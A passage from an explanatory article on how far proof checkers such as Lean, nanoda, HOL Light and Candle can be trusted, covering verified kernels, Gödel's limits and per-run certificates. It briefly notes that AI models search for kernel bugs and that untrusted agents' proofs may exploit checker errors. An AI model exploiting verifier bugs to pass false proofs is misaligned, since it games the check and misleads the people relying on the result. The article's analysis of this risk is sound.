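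The remaining bug was also in nanoda, although the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel bug that Kumar's Collatz proof exploited, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore make a false proof harder to construct, but a determined attacker may still find an error in each.

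#### Verified kernels

Some proof checkers have themselves been verified, at least in part. Participants in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz mention HOL Light, parts of which have been verified with HOL Light itself, and Milawa, a theorem prover that runs on Jitawa, a verified runtime system. More recently, researchers built Candle, a version of HOL Light in CakeML, and proved it sound down to its machine code. Such a proof rules out programming errors like the overflowing counter.

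Proving the checker correct does not remove the need for trust, because a program had to check that proof too. Also, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so John Harrison had to add an axiom to cover the full logic when he verified HOL Light. Somebody must eventually trust a logic, a checker and a processor without further proof.

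Large program verifiers are further from this standard. Losavio and colleagues note that verifying such a tool end to end is not yet feasible. It is more practical for the verifier to produce a certificate for each run, which a small checker can confirm. Philipp's agents did this for the solver that Verus uses, but not for the part of Verus that generates the solver's queries.

Proving the checker is therefore worthwhile, though the sceptic is right that some trust remains. The proof replaces trust in code that perhaps three people had read with trust in a public kernel, whose results other programs can recheck and whose errors attackers have fewer opportunities to exploit. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, wrote in the same discussion that he had never seen work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms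 or proofs of irrelevant properties. He wrote that before AI models began searching for kernel bugs, so it is less reassuring about proofs from untrusted agents. For a short proof that an engineer has read, the missing rule about swaps is still much more likely to cause a collision than an error in Lean is.
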